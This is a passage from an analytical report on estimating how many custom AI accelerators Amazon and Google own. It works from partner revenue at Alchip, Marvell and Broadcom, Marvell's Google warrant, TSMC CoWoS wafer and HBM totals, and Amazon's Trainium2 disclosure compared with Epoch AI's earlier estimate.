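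Amazon uses two of these arrangements for its Trainium3 chip, according to SemiAnalysis's *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). Annapurna designs the chip's logic, and Synopsys, a supplier of chip designs and software, licenses Annapurna the circuits that carry data on and off the chip. Alchip turns the design into a physical layout and designs the package. TSMC then prints the chip from either of two mask sets, the stencils that carry a design onto a wafer. Alchip owns one set (codenamed Anita) and buys the components for those chips from TSMC. Annapurna owns the other (Mariana) and buys the components itself.

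Alchip did a similar amount of design work for both versions but should book less revenue from Mariana, which Patel and colleagues expected to make up most of the volume. Its average revenue per Trainium3 therefore depends on the mix of the two versions, which Amazon can change. Suppose Alchip received $2,000 for each Anita chip and $200 for each Mariana chip. If Anita's share of production fell from 40% to 20%, Alchip's average revenue per chip would fall from $920 to $560. Even if total production stayed the same, an outsider who didn't know the mix had changed would conclude from Alchip's revenue that Trainium3 production had dropped by 39%.

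Amazon has also changed partners between generations. Marvell designed Trainium2, but development took too long, and Alchip had to help with the interposer, the layer that connects the dies and memory inside the package. Marvell then lost the Trainium3 design to Alchip. Marvell's accelerator revenue from Amazon could therefore fall during the move from Trainium2 to Trainium3 while Amazon's total number of chips rises.

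Trainium4 may be even harder to track through partner revenue. Patel and colleagues expected Alchip to lead the physical design of two versions, and other design houses to be involved as well. One version would connect chips with Nvidia's NVLink technology, which requires an extra piece of silicon, so some of Amazon's spending on Trainium4 could appear in Nvidia's revenue.

### What a Trainium2 costs

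SemiAnalysis puts Amazon's cost for a Trainium2 at about $4,000, which Epoch AI considers plausible. An Nvidia H100 sells for more than $20,000, but most of that is Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that even an Nvidia B200, a more complex chip with twice as much memory as a Trainium2, costs only about $6,400 to make. Amazon does much of the design work itself and leaves its partners little profit, so it should pay fairly close to the manufacturing cost.

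Trainium2 is cheap per chip but less so per unit of computing. Each chip provides 0.66 H100e, which works out to about $6,100 per H100e. Google's v6e, which came out at about the same time, costs about $4,400 per H100e at Epoch AI's median price, even with Broadcom's margin included. Trainium2's large memory probably explains some of the difference.

Amazon's total cost per Trainium2 chip is $4,000, but Marvell may receive only part of that, so dividing Marvell's revenue by $4,000 is not a reliable way to count chips. At Epoch AI's memory prices of $10 to $20 a gigabyte, Trainium2's 96 gigabytes of HBM cost roughly $1,000 to $1,900. If Amazon buys the memory directly, Marvell receives at most $2,100 to $3,000 per chip, and less if Amazon also pays TSMC directly.

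Judging roughly from its accounts, Marvell probably received well under Amazon's full cost of $4,000 per Trainium2 chip, or didn't supply all of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 of them in the second half of 2025, or 325,000 a quarter, which would have cost $1.3 billion a quarter at $4,000 each. Marvell's entire data centre revenue was only about $1.5 billion in the quarter that ended around the start of November 2025. If Marvell had resold every Trainium2 at Amazon's full cost, just $200 million of that revenue would have come from all its network switches, storage chips and optical products, which is hard to believe.

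### Marvell's results combine too many products

Marvell reported revenue of $3.155 billion for the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, up 52% from a year earlier. Its data centre revenue rose 75% to $2.65 billion, or 84% of the total, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). This segment covers AI systems, AI servers, ordinary servers, Ethernet switches, storage and the connections between data centres. Marvell expects the segment's revenue to more than double, year on year, in the current quarter.

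Little of the segment's 75% growth can safely be attributed to accelerators. Marvell had told investors to expect growth of more than 20% in custom chips for fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, and more than 70% in optical products, according to the research and advisory firm Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026). If custom revenue grew by only 20%, applying the segment's 75% growth rate to it would give a figure 46% too high. The error is probably smaller for the latest quarter, because in August Marvell (2026) predicted "a significant acceleration in our Custom business" from the second half of the fiscal year. It gave no dollar figure for that business.

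Even a separate figure for custom chips would include many products that are not accelerators. Marvell also designs what it calls XPU-attach chips, which sit alongside an accelerator and handle tasks such as networking or memory access. Futurum reports that Marvell has 12 custom devices under way for the four largest American hyperscalers, only three of which are accelerators, and another six for newer AI customers. Marvell forecasts a 2028 market of $40.8 billion for custom accelerators and $14.6 billion for attached chips. If its sales had the same mix, about a quarter of its custom revenue would come from attached chips, and its project list suggests the share could be higher.

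Future growth will be just as hard to divide up. Marvell expects its custom revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, according to Futurum's *Marvell Q1 FY 2027 Raises Full-Year Outlook on AI Data Center Demand*, because of growth in existing programmes, higher volumes in more than ten attached-chip programmes, and a new accelerator for a large unnamed customer. The number of attached chips could still help someone estimate the number of accelerators, but only if they knew how many attached chips the owner installs per accelerator.

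One published figure for Marvell's accelerator business looks wrong. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Marvell projected up to $11 billion in revenue from custom AI chips for 2026. Marvell's revenue from all products was $8.3 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, and it forecasts $3.9 billion for the final quarter, for a total of $12.2 billion. Custom chips can't account for $11 billion of that total, because the whole data centre segment made up only 84% of revenue in the latest quarter. Marvell's target for all custom products is just over $10 billion in fiscal 2029. The $11 billion was probably a forecast for the whole company. At $4,000 per chip, treating it as custom chip revenue would add 2.75 million accelerators to a count.

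### Monthly figures from Taiwan

Alchip and MediaTek publish their revenue more often than Broadcom or Marvell because Taiwan requires listed companies to report each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. These reports can help date changes in production, such as the month when a new chip began shipping in quantity. Alchip is small enough that one large accelerator programme can noticeably change its monthly revenue. MediaTek's reports are less useful because it sells so many phone chips that strong phone-chip sales can hide a weak month for TPUs.

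Companies also disclose in their annual accounts the revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of sales, though they often replace the customer's name with a letter. If outsiders can work out that "Customer A" is Amazon, they can calculate what Amazon paid Alchip that year. That would remove the uncertainty about customer shares found at Broadcom, but not the contract problem, because Amazon's payments would combine design fees, charges for Anita chips that include the cost of components, and charges for Mariana chips that don't.

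A rise in monthly revenue is decent evidence that chips have started shipping, but weak evidence of how many. Even the inferred timing can be wrong if the increase comes from a design fee or a change in who buys the components.

### How Google divided the TPU work

Tom's Hardware reports that Google developed seven TPU generations with Broadcom, starting in 2014. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, Broadcom earns a margin of about $7,000 on each Ironwood TPU, which gives Google a strong reason to find other partners. With a second partner, Google can move some of the work away from Broadcom or threaten to do so in negotiations.

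MediaTek, which also worked on Ironwood, is developing the TPU 8t training chip with Google, while Broadcom is shipping TPU 8i. Futurum instead describes Broadcom as under contract to design and supply TPU generations through 2031, and MediaTek as able to supply cost-optimised variants. A large training chip does not fit that description well, so it is safer not to assume that each partner will make only one kind of chip.

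The terms of MediaTek's contract matter more for counting. If MediaTek buys the wafers and memory and sells finished chips, a method like Epoch AI's could work for TPU 8t, given an estimate of the chip's price. If Google buys the memory, the same number of chips would bring MediaTek much less revenue. In either case, anyone counting from Broadcom's revenue alone would mistake a shift of work to MediaTek for a fall in TPU purchases.

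Marvell joined the group in July 2026. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to American investors, lists five kinds of product under the agreement: inference accelerators, storage controllers, networking controllers, memory controllers, and near-memory compute, which processes data close to where it is stored. Only the first is clearly an accelerator. A near-memory chip may do some of the arithmetic for an AI model, which raises the same counting question as the SRAM chip in Trainium3SR.

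Futurum does not expect meaningful amounts of this revenue before fiscal 2028. Marvell's management said its earlier targets already included the Google programmes through fiscal 2028 and that the agreement would matter more from fiscal 2029, according to the investment site INDmoney's *marvell q2 earnings analysis why mrvl stock falling*.

### Could Google's share warrant become a chip counter?

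The agreement came with a warrant that gives Google the right to buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 2033. Google earns most of that right by buying Marvell's custom products. Those shares vest (become available to Google) in 240 equal tranches of about 240,000, one for every $500 million of revenue from Google's purchases. Purchases count from Marvell's third quarter of fiscal 2027, which has just ended, to the end of fiscal 2033.

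Futurum calls the vesting schedule "a public meter" of Google's purchases. If Marvell reports how many tranches have vested, outsiders will know Google's cumulative spending to within $500 million. One vested tranche could mean anything from $500 million to almost $1 billion, but after 20 tranches the range would be $10 billion to $10.5 billion, an uncertainty of 5%. Outsiders have no comparable information about Google's spending with Broadcom.

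Another 1,360,867 shares vest in quarterly instalments during the first year, regardless of how much Google buys. An estimate of Google's orders based on vested shares would be $2.8 billion too high if it counted these as purchase tranches.

Estimating the number of chips from this spending is much harder. If Marvell sold Google an inference accelerator for $5,000, a $500 million tranche spent entirely on that chip would represent 100,000 accelerators, while a tranche spent on storage controllers would represent none. Dividing the revenue by the lowest plausible price would normally give an upper limit on the number of accelerators, but not if Google buys the components itself and pays Marvell much less per chip. At $200 per chip, $500 million could represent 2.5 million accelerators. Google could also shift its purchases between product types from year to year without affecting the vesting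 schedule.

The maximum is not a forecast either, because all 240 tranches would require $120 billion of purchases and Marvell's filing discloses no minimum order. Futurum points out that reaching the maximum would take nearly $18 billion a year from Google alone, far above Marvell's target for all its custom customers in fiscal 2029. Amazon also holds a Marvell warrant, which the companies expanded to include optical interconnects, according to Futurum's *Marvell Q3 FY 2026 Posts Record Revenue, Higher Data Center Outlook*, so vesting under that warrant would not cleanly measure Trainium purchases either.

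The milestones could become good evidence of volume if Marvell also published accelerator revenue separately and outsiders knew who bought the parts. Outsiders would need less additional information if a milestone were set in physical units. For example, the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI a warrant in October 2025 and tied vesting to the deployment of 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Futurum. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from the gigawatts deployed and the power each system draws, without knowing their price.

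## Can wafer, packaging and memory orders give an independent count?

A Trainium3 contains the same silicon and memory whether Alchip or Amazon buys the parts. Counting parts instead of money would therefore avoid the contract problem, and only a few suppliers make them. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic wafers, which become processor dies, and does nearly all CoWoS packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. None of them publishes its orders by customer, so outsiders must work from totals.

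Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents the most detailed public attempt. Its model estimates how much logic, packaging and memory went into chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. As of late November 2026, the data still ended in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

### What the suppliers publish

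TSMC reports its quarterly wafer revenue by process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Its 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is about 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's median price of $20,000 each, or 364,000 to 471,000 across its price range. SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000. Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, possibly because Epoch AI uses one price all year while TSMC's average price changes with its customers and products.

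A 10% disagreement over total wafer output matters because in-house chips use so little of it. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that 5% of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers intended for smartphones in 2026 would make about 300,000 Ironwoods, or about 14 per wafer. At that rate, the 310,000 Ironwoods in Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 took about 23,000 wafers, less than 6% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in a single quarter. That share is smaller than the disagreement over the total, so subtracting other customers' wafers from the total can't give a reliable count of Ironwoods.

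Logic wafers may become more useful for counting AI chips as AI takes a larger share of them. Epoch AI attributes about 10% of 2025's advanced logic capacity to the four designers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. But their figures include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers, which an analyst would have to subtract before counting accelerators.

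TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes capacity grew steadily between the two dates and adds up the monthly figures. The midpoints of the two ranges give about 645,000 wafers for 2025.

Capacity equals output only when the packaging lines are full. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% to 99% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only 83% to 86% for the rest of 2025. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Capacity was therefore probably a better guide to output in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

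For memory, the best public figures are annual totals. Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates each quarter's market by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron had almost $2 billion of HBM revenue in its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025, so the whole market was about $10 billion if Micron's share was 20%, or about $8 billion if it was 25%. The shares are estimates by Counterpoint Research, so Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual totals than in any one quarter.

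### From wafers to chips

Epoch AI converts chips into parts with three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. The first formula applies to chips with one compute die. An Ironwood has two, so the number of dies per wafer has to be halved.

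An outsider who starts with an estimate of CoWoS wafers turns the second formula around:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

The main difficulty with Ironwood is estimating the number of packages per wafer, because Google hasn't published the size of the interposer under the dies and memory. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* describes four HBM stacks on each side of the compute dies. Epoch AI assumes each stack is 11 millimetres square, so four in a row take up at least 44 millimetres. With a little space between the parts, a square interposer would need sides of about 46 millimetres, and more if the compute dies are large.

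The table shows how many Ironwoods 10,000 CoWoS wafers would yield at three possible interposer sizes. It assumes that TSMC lays out square interposers in a regular grid on a 300-millimetre wafer and leaves the outer 3 millimetres unused. The yields cover Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, which Epoch assumes TPUs use.

| Side of interposer | Packages per wafer | Chips at 95% yield | Chips at 97% yield | Chips at 99% yield |
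|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 mm | 24 | 228,000 | 232,800 | 237,600 |
| 50 mm | 21 | 199,500 | 203,700 | 207,900 |
| 53 mm | 16 | 152,000 | 155,200 | 158,400 |

Raising the yield from the lowest value to the highest adds only 4% to the chip count. Making each side of the package 7 millimetres longer cuts the count by a third, partly because larger squares waste more space at the edge of a round wafer. An analyst who knows the exact number of wafers but guesses the package size from a photograph can easily get the chip count wrong by 20%.

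A JP Morgan forecast points towards the larger sizes. According to iTiger, an investment site, the bank expected 3.7 million TPUs in 2026, with 230,000 CoWoS wafers going to Broadcom and 18,000 to MediaTek. That is 15 TPUs per wafer if every wafer went to TPUs, or about 18 if a fifth of Broadcom's wafers went to its other customers. The forecast may also include eighth-generation chips with packages of a different size.

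Memory orders give a less precise count because suppliers report them in dollars. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 192 gigabytes of HBM per chip. At Epoch AI's range of memory prices and a 97% packaging yield, $1 billion of HBM is enough for 253,000 to 505,000 Ironwoods. If suppliers reported the gigabytes delivered to each customer, the price would not matter, and 192 million gigabytes would mean about 970,000 Ironwoods at the same yield.

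### Eight to ten weeks earlier

Wafers and memory are used weeks before Broadcom sells the finished chip, so comparing them fairly with sales requires shifting one set of dates. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a chip's logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale and that the chip enters CoWoS packaging about two weeks later.

Because a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 (77%) of the logic for each quarter's sales to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, it rounds the fraction to two thirds. On this basis, the CoWoS wafers used in 2025 went into a third of the chips sold in the first quarter of 2025, all those sold in the rest of the year, and two thirds of those sold in the first quarter of 2026.

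Epoch AI estimates that Google's CoWoS use grew 59% in a year, from 51,000 wafers to 81,000, or about 7% every eight weeks. Counting the chips sold in 2025 without adjusting for the eight-week delay between packaging and sale would therefore understate the wafers Google used in 2025 by about 7%.

The delays are approximate. Epoch AI gives ranges of 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 14 weeks for logic. An earlier version of its model used 16 weeks for logic, and its FAQ gives 12. The choice of delay has little effect on an annual total but can move a large order from one quarter into another.

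Because of the delay, part of the wafer estimate for 2025 depends on chips sold in 2026. Epoch AI's prices imply that Google received about 545,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026, rather than the published 441,000. Using the higher figure would raise Google's 2025 total by about 3,000 wafers, or 4%, assuming the same mix of chips and 21 Ironwoods per wafer.

### Did Google's wafers match its chips?

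Epoch AI estimates that TPUs used 81,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or about 13% of the supply. Epoch AI calculated this number from the revenue-based TPU count, so it cannot confirm that count, and the independent evidence comes from outside estimates. Global Semi Research put Google's demand at about 80,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's figure. JP Morgan estimated 96,000, but that covers all of Broadcom's orders, which could include Meta's chips.

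JP Morgan also estimated wafers for Nvidia and AMD, which helps explain the gap.

| Customer | Year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | JP Morgan compared with Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 3% higher |
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 8% lower |
| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 5% lower |
| Google; all of Broadcom for JP Morgan | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 | 37% higher |
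| Google; all of Broadcom for JP Morgan | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 | 19% higher |

JP Morgan and Epoch AI agree closely on the merchant chip companies, so their difference over Broadcom probably isn't due to a general disagreement about packaging. Meta's chips account for some of it. In 2024, Meta's spending was about 12% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue. If its chips also took 12% of the wafers, Google used about 62,000, still 21% more than Epoch AI's estimate. In 2025, Google's estimated $12 billion in spending was about 92% of Broadcom's accelerator revenue. The same share of wafers would be about 89,000, or 9% more than Epoch AI's estimate. If JP Morgan is right, Epoch AI either missed some TPUs or assumed that too many fit on each wafer.

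Even perfect agreement on wafers would be weaker evidence about chips, because an error in the number of TPUs can cancel an error in the number of packages per wafer. If Epoch AI had overestimated both by 20%, its wafer count would still be right.

The number of TPUs per wafer also changes quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly table, adjusted for the packaging delay, implies about 2.25 million TPUs from the 51,000 wafers of 2024, or 44 per wafer. The table lacks most of the fourth quarter of 2025. Assuming a total for that quarter between 600,000 TPUs and the number implied by October's rate gives 2.6 to 2.8 million TPUs for the year from 81,000 wafers, or 32 to 34 per wafer. Google was moving from the small v5e to the v6e and then to Ironwood. Applying 2024's ratio to 2025's wafers would have given an estimate of 3.6 million TPUs, roughly a third too many.

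### Are the outside estimates independent?

The two methods share at least one input. Epoch AI uses reports of how TSMC allots its packaging capacity to help estimate a TPU's packaging cost, which it uses in the revenue-based count. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000, so at 20 good packages per wafer, packaging costs $600, or 12% of an Ironwood's manufacturing cost. A 20% error in the packaging cost would therefore change the total cost, and the count, by less than 3%.

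SemiWiki, an industry website, puts Google's share of CoWoS demand in 2025 at 13%, the same as Epoch AI. This check is less independent because Epoch AI applies its share to a total calculated using SemiWiki's capacity estimates. If those estimates were too high, the shares could still match while both sources had the same error. Comparing wafer counts directly, as with Global Semi Research's figure of 80,000, avoids this problem.

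It's harder to know where the analysts' numbers come from, because JP Morgan has not published its method. An analyst with contacts at equipment makers and packaging firms might have evidence of orders, but might also adjust the wafer estimate until it fits Broadcom's revenue. In that case the wafer estimate would not be an independent check on the revenue method.

TrendForce estimated that Google accounted for 9% of the HBM market by value in 2025 and Amazon for 8%, while Epoch AI's estimates are 8% and 6%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not count memory that Google's and Amazon's partners have bought but not yet used, which could explain why its figures are lower. The gap could also mean that Epoch AI's estimates include too few chips, especially for Amazon.

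This evidence makes a very large error in the 2025 TPU count unlikely. If Google had received twice as many TPUs, it would have needed about 160,000 CoWoS wafers, far more than JP Morgan's figure for all of Broadcom's customers. The evidence cannot show whether the count is 10% too low. A company's own total would be a better test, and Amazon's disclosure for Trainium2 allows such a test of Morgan Stanley's packaging-based forecast.

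### The wafers nobody can assign

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The other 13%, about 84,000 wafers, could include chips from Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and other companies that its model does not track. Some of it is probably idle capacity or parts waiting at suppliers, and some may be error in the estimate. If JP Morgan is right about Broadcom, up to 15,000 of these wafers went into Broadcom's other chips or into TPUs that Epoch AI missed.

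The remaining 84,000 wafers set a rough upper limit on any hidden stock of chips. At 20 usable packages per wafer, they could hold 1.7 million large accelerators like Ironwood. Those would provide about 4 million H100e, which is substantial next to the more than 10 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all the designers in its sales data in 2025. At 33 smaller packages per wafer, the limit would be 2.8 million chips.

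Memory gives a tighter limit for large chips. The four designers used about 90% of the HBM market in 2025, which leaves around $3.5 billion. At $15 a gigabyte, that would supply about 1.2 million chips with 192 gigabytes each. An Ironwood-like chip needs both CoWoS and HBM, so the lower of the two limits applies. Chips with half as much memory would raise the HBM limit to 2.4 million.

These limits depend on uncertain totals. Estimates of how many wafers TSMC could package in 2025 range from 600,000 to 690,000. Subtracting the four designers' roughly 560,000 leaves 40,000 to 130,000, so a 7% error in the total changes the remainder by more than half. In the earlier version of Epoch AI's model, the four designers used over 90% of capacity, leaving less than 10%.

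Epoch AI trusts the annual remainders more than the quarterly ones. In its simulations, the four designers' use of CoWoS almost never exceeded the full-year supply for 2025, and their use of HBM exceeded it in about 5% of runs. The four designers appear to have used 99% of the packaging in January to March 2025, but in many runs they used more than TSMC could supply that quarter. A small remainder in that quarter is therefore poor evidence that other companies made few chips.

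### What happened to the HBM in late 2024

HBM that can't be assigned to known chip designers can still reflect real purchases by other buyers. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not assign about $2.65 billion of HBM, around 36% of the market, to the four American designers. Chinese companies reportedly bought as much HBM as they could before new US restrictions on exports to China took effect at the end of that December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December alone.

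Epoch AI assumes that most of these were 16-gigabyte stacks, priced at $12 to $15 a gigabyte. Together they would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, between half and two thirds of the remainder. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four such stacks, so the December shipments alone could have supplied about 1.75 million chips.

The remainder's size alone would not have been enough to identify the stockpile, because the four designers took only 64% to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, leaving at least 32% unassigned. The clearer change came in the first quarter of 2025, when the remainder fell by $1.7 billion to about $940 million, or 15% of the market. That drop is close to the estimated value of Samsung's December shipments, which makes stockpiling a good explanation.

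Analysts needed trade reports to connect the missing memory with China. The remainder alone would have shown that someone was buying a lot of HBM, but not who, or whether the buyer had made any chips. Stored memory doesn't add to the number of accelerators until someone packages it with a processor.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Epoch AI's packaging total covers only TSMC's CoWoS lines, but other companies offer similar processes. DIGITIMES forecast that Amkor and ASE would together reach 17,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC. That rate equals 204,000 wafers a year, more than twice the unassigned 84,000. For 2026, DIGITIMES put global capacity at 1.3 million wafers, of which 28%, or about 364,000, was "CoWoS-like".

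Packaging by other firms could also cause an inventory to miss untracked chips within TSMC's own total. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would need 595,000 wafers in 2026, with TSMC packaging 510,000 of them and other firms the remaining 14%. If other firms also packaged 14% of Nvidia's 377,000 wafers in 2025, subtracting all 377,000 from TSMC's capacity would understate the capacity left for other customers by about 54,000 wafers. The remainder would be 138,000 wafers instead of 84,000.

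CoWoS is also becoming less specific to AI accelerators. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to need more of it in 2027 for ordinary processors that run AI agents. Treating all of AMD's CoWoS wafers as accelerators would therefore give too high a count. But an accelerator built around SRAM, like the companion chip in Trainium3SR, needs no HBM and may not need CoWoS, so it could be missing from both the packaging and memory totals.

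A wafer count doesn't depend on chip prices, but it doesn't show who owns the chips, because analysts usually list the company that places the order, such as Broadcom or MediaTek. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), TSMC was giving Amazon's Annapurna more 3-nanometre capacity in September 2026. A count of Trainium wafers would need to include both Annapurna's orders and any that Alchip placed for Amazon.

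TSMC is expanding so quickly that even its total CoWoS output is hard to estimate. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI assumes a capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reports a target of 125,000, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates 130,000. Replacing Epoch AI's midpoint with 130,000 would raise the estimated supply for all of 2026 by 18%, from 1.02 million wafers to 1.2 million. If the four designers used 87% of the smaller total, the same number of wafers would be 74% of the larger one, and the unassigned share would double from 13% to 26%.

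### Fubon's 12 to 15 million TPUs

Readers can easily mistake forecasts of future orders for counts. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* reports that Fubon Research, a Taiwanese brokerage's research arm, expects Google to order 12 to 15 million TPUs in 2028, based on Fubon's own checks of Google's plans. An earlier forecast, in Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, was 7 million for 2028. Peddie also notes that the forecast for 2026 had doubled from 2 million to 4 million.

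Fubon expects the 2028 TPU, the v9, to have four compute dies, twice as many as Ironwood. If the package is also twice as large, about 10 might fit on a wafer. By the packaging formula, Fubon's 12 to 15 million chips would then take 1.2 to 1.5 million CoWoS wafers at a 97% yield. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI expects 260,000 by 2028. Even if TSMC ran at 260,000 a month throughout 2028, Google would need 40% to 50% of TSMC's capacity, up from about 13% in 2025.

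Fubon doubts that TSMC could supply so much and calls Intel's supply "a must by 2028". It had already forecast fewer TPUs for 2026 than other analysts did because of limits on CoWoS, according to Wccftech's *Google TPU may deliver impressive performance*. The 12 to 15 million figure is best read as what Google would like to buy if it can find enough manufacturers.

Intel's competing process, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Chiam and colleagues report that both TPU and Trainium are adopting it to different degrees. Google has to choose early because, according to Tom's Hardware, designers must develop dies for a particular packaging technology, and Intel's and TSMC's are incompatible. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Intel has won orders for 3 million TPUs. If Fubon's total for 2028 includes those TPUs, a count based on TSMC's CoWoS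 wafers would miss a fifth to a quarter of Google's chips that year. The HBM makers' sales would still include the memory for those TPUs, and TSMC's logic revenue would still include the compute dies if TSMC made them.

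## What do the owners disclose, and how did it change estimates of Trainium?

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". This mistake is useful to examine because outsiders can rarely compare their estimate of an in-house chip with the owner's count.

### Scaling up from two campuses

Amazon had no design partner whose revenue Epoch AI could use as a proxy for Trainium sales, so Epoch AI started from Project Rainier, the data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI tracks two of the project's campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi, using satellite images and Amazon's statements. The images show the buildings and the equipment around them, but not how many chips are inside.

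Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025, with a 90% interval of 500,000 to 1 million. Amazon's statements narrowed that interval, because the company confirmed nearly 500,000 chips in October and planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated about 320,000 chips at Madison, with a proportionally wider interval of 190,000 to 540,000. It assumed that Madison mainly uses Trainium2, because Amazon has confirmed that chip only at New Carlisle.

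The two campuses add up to 1,034,000 chips. To get from there to the whole fleet, Epoch AI divided by two shares:

all Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI set Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips at 70% to 85%. The upper limit comes from a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, before most of Rainier existed, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year.

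Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips, and called this a rough guess. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user and needed far more of the chips than Amazon's own services did. Amazon also reported in October 2025 that its Trainium2 business had grown 150% in a quarter, just as Rainier was starting up. Growth of 150% means that 60% of the quarter's revenue was new. If nearly all the new revenue came from Rainier, its campuses already held around 60% of the rented fleet.

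Multiplying the midpoints of the two shares gives 58%, which implies a fleet of about 1.8 million chips. Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval. But Epoch AI wrote up this version after Amazon's announcement. Its estimate of 2.5 million, published before the announcement and based on the same evidence, is a fairer test of the method. That estimate was 79% too high.

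Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure on March 23. This removed 1.1 million chips, or about 730,000 H100e, from its database. That is as much computing power as the 310,000 Ironwoods it thinks Google received in the first quarter of 2026.

### Which assumption was wrong?

If the campus counts were right, Rainier held 74% of all Trainium2 chips. The table shows what other shares would imply for the same 1,034,000 chips.

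| Rainier's share of all Trainium2 | Implied fleet | Chips outside the two campuses |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2.5 million | 1.47 million |
| 58% | 1.78 million | 750,000 |
| 74% | 1.4 million | 370,000 |

Epoch AI had decent evidence about the chips at the two campuses but almost none about those elsewhere. Its first estimate implied about 1.5 million chips at other sites, four times as many as Amazon's total allows.

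Splitting the share into two factors probably made this worse. Epoch AI thought Rainier likely had more than 60% of the Trainium chips in Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's share must be larger than Rainier's, because Anthropic also used chips elsewhere. If Rainier had 60% of the fleet and 85% of Anthropic's chips, Anthropic had 71% of the fleet. But Epoch AI let Anthropic's share go as low as 60%. If Rainier had 70% of Anthropic's chips, that gives Rainier only 42% of the fleet, which is almost exactly the share behind the 2.5 million figure. Chips that Amazon kept for its own use could explain some of the gap, since the 60% for Rainier covered only chips in the cloud.

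The campus counts may also have been too high. If the two campuses held 58% of the fleet, Epoch AI's midpoint, a fleet of 1.4 million chips would put about 810,000 there, 21% fewer than Epoch AI estimated but well within its intervals. In the February announcement, Amazon said Rainier had "500,000+" Trainium2 chips, half of Epoch AI's count. Amazon's number may have been out of date, since it hardly differs from October's, or it may have covered only New Carlisle.

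Epoch AI's revised timeline gives another reason to doubt the campus counts. In that timeline, Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, or 750,000 in total. Epoch AI also estimates that about 750,000 were running at the two campuses by mid-2025. Both estimates can be right only if every Trainium2 chip Amazon had received was at Rainier, including those Anthropic was using before Rainier opened. Either deliveries came earlier than in the timeline or the campuses had fewer chips than estimated.

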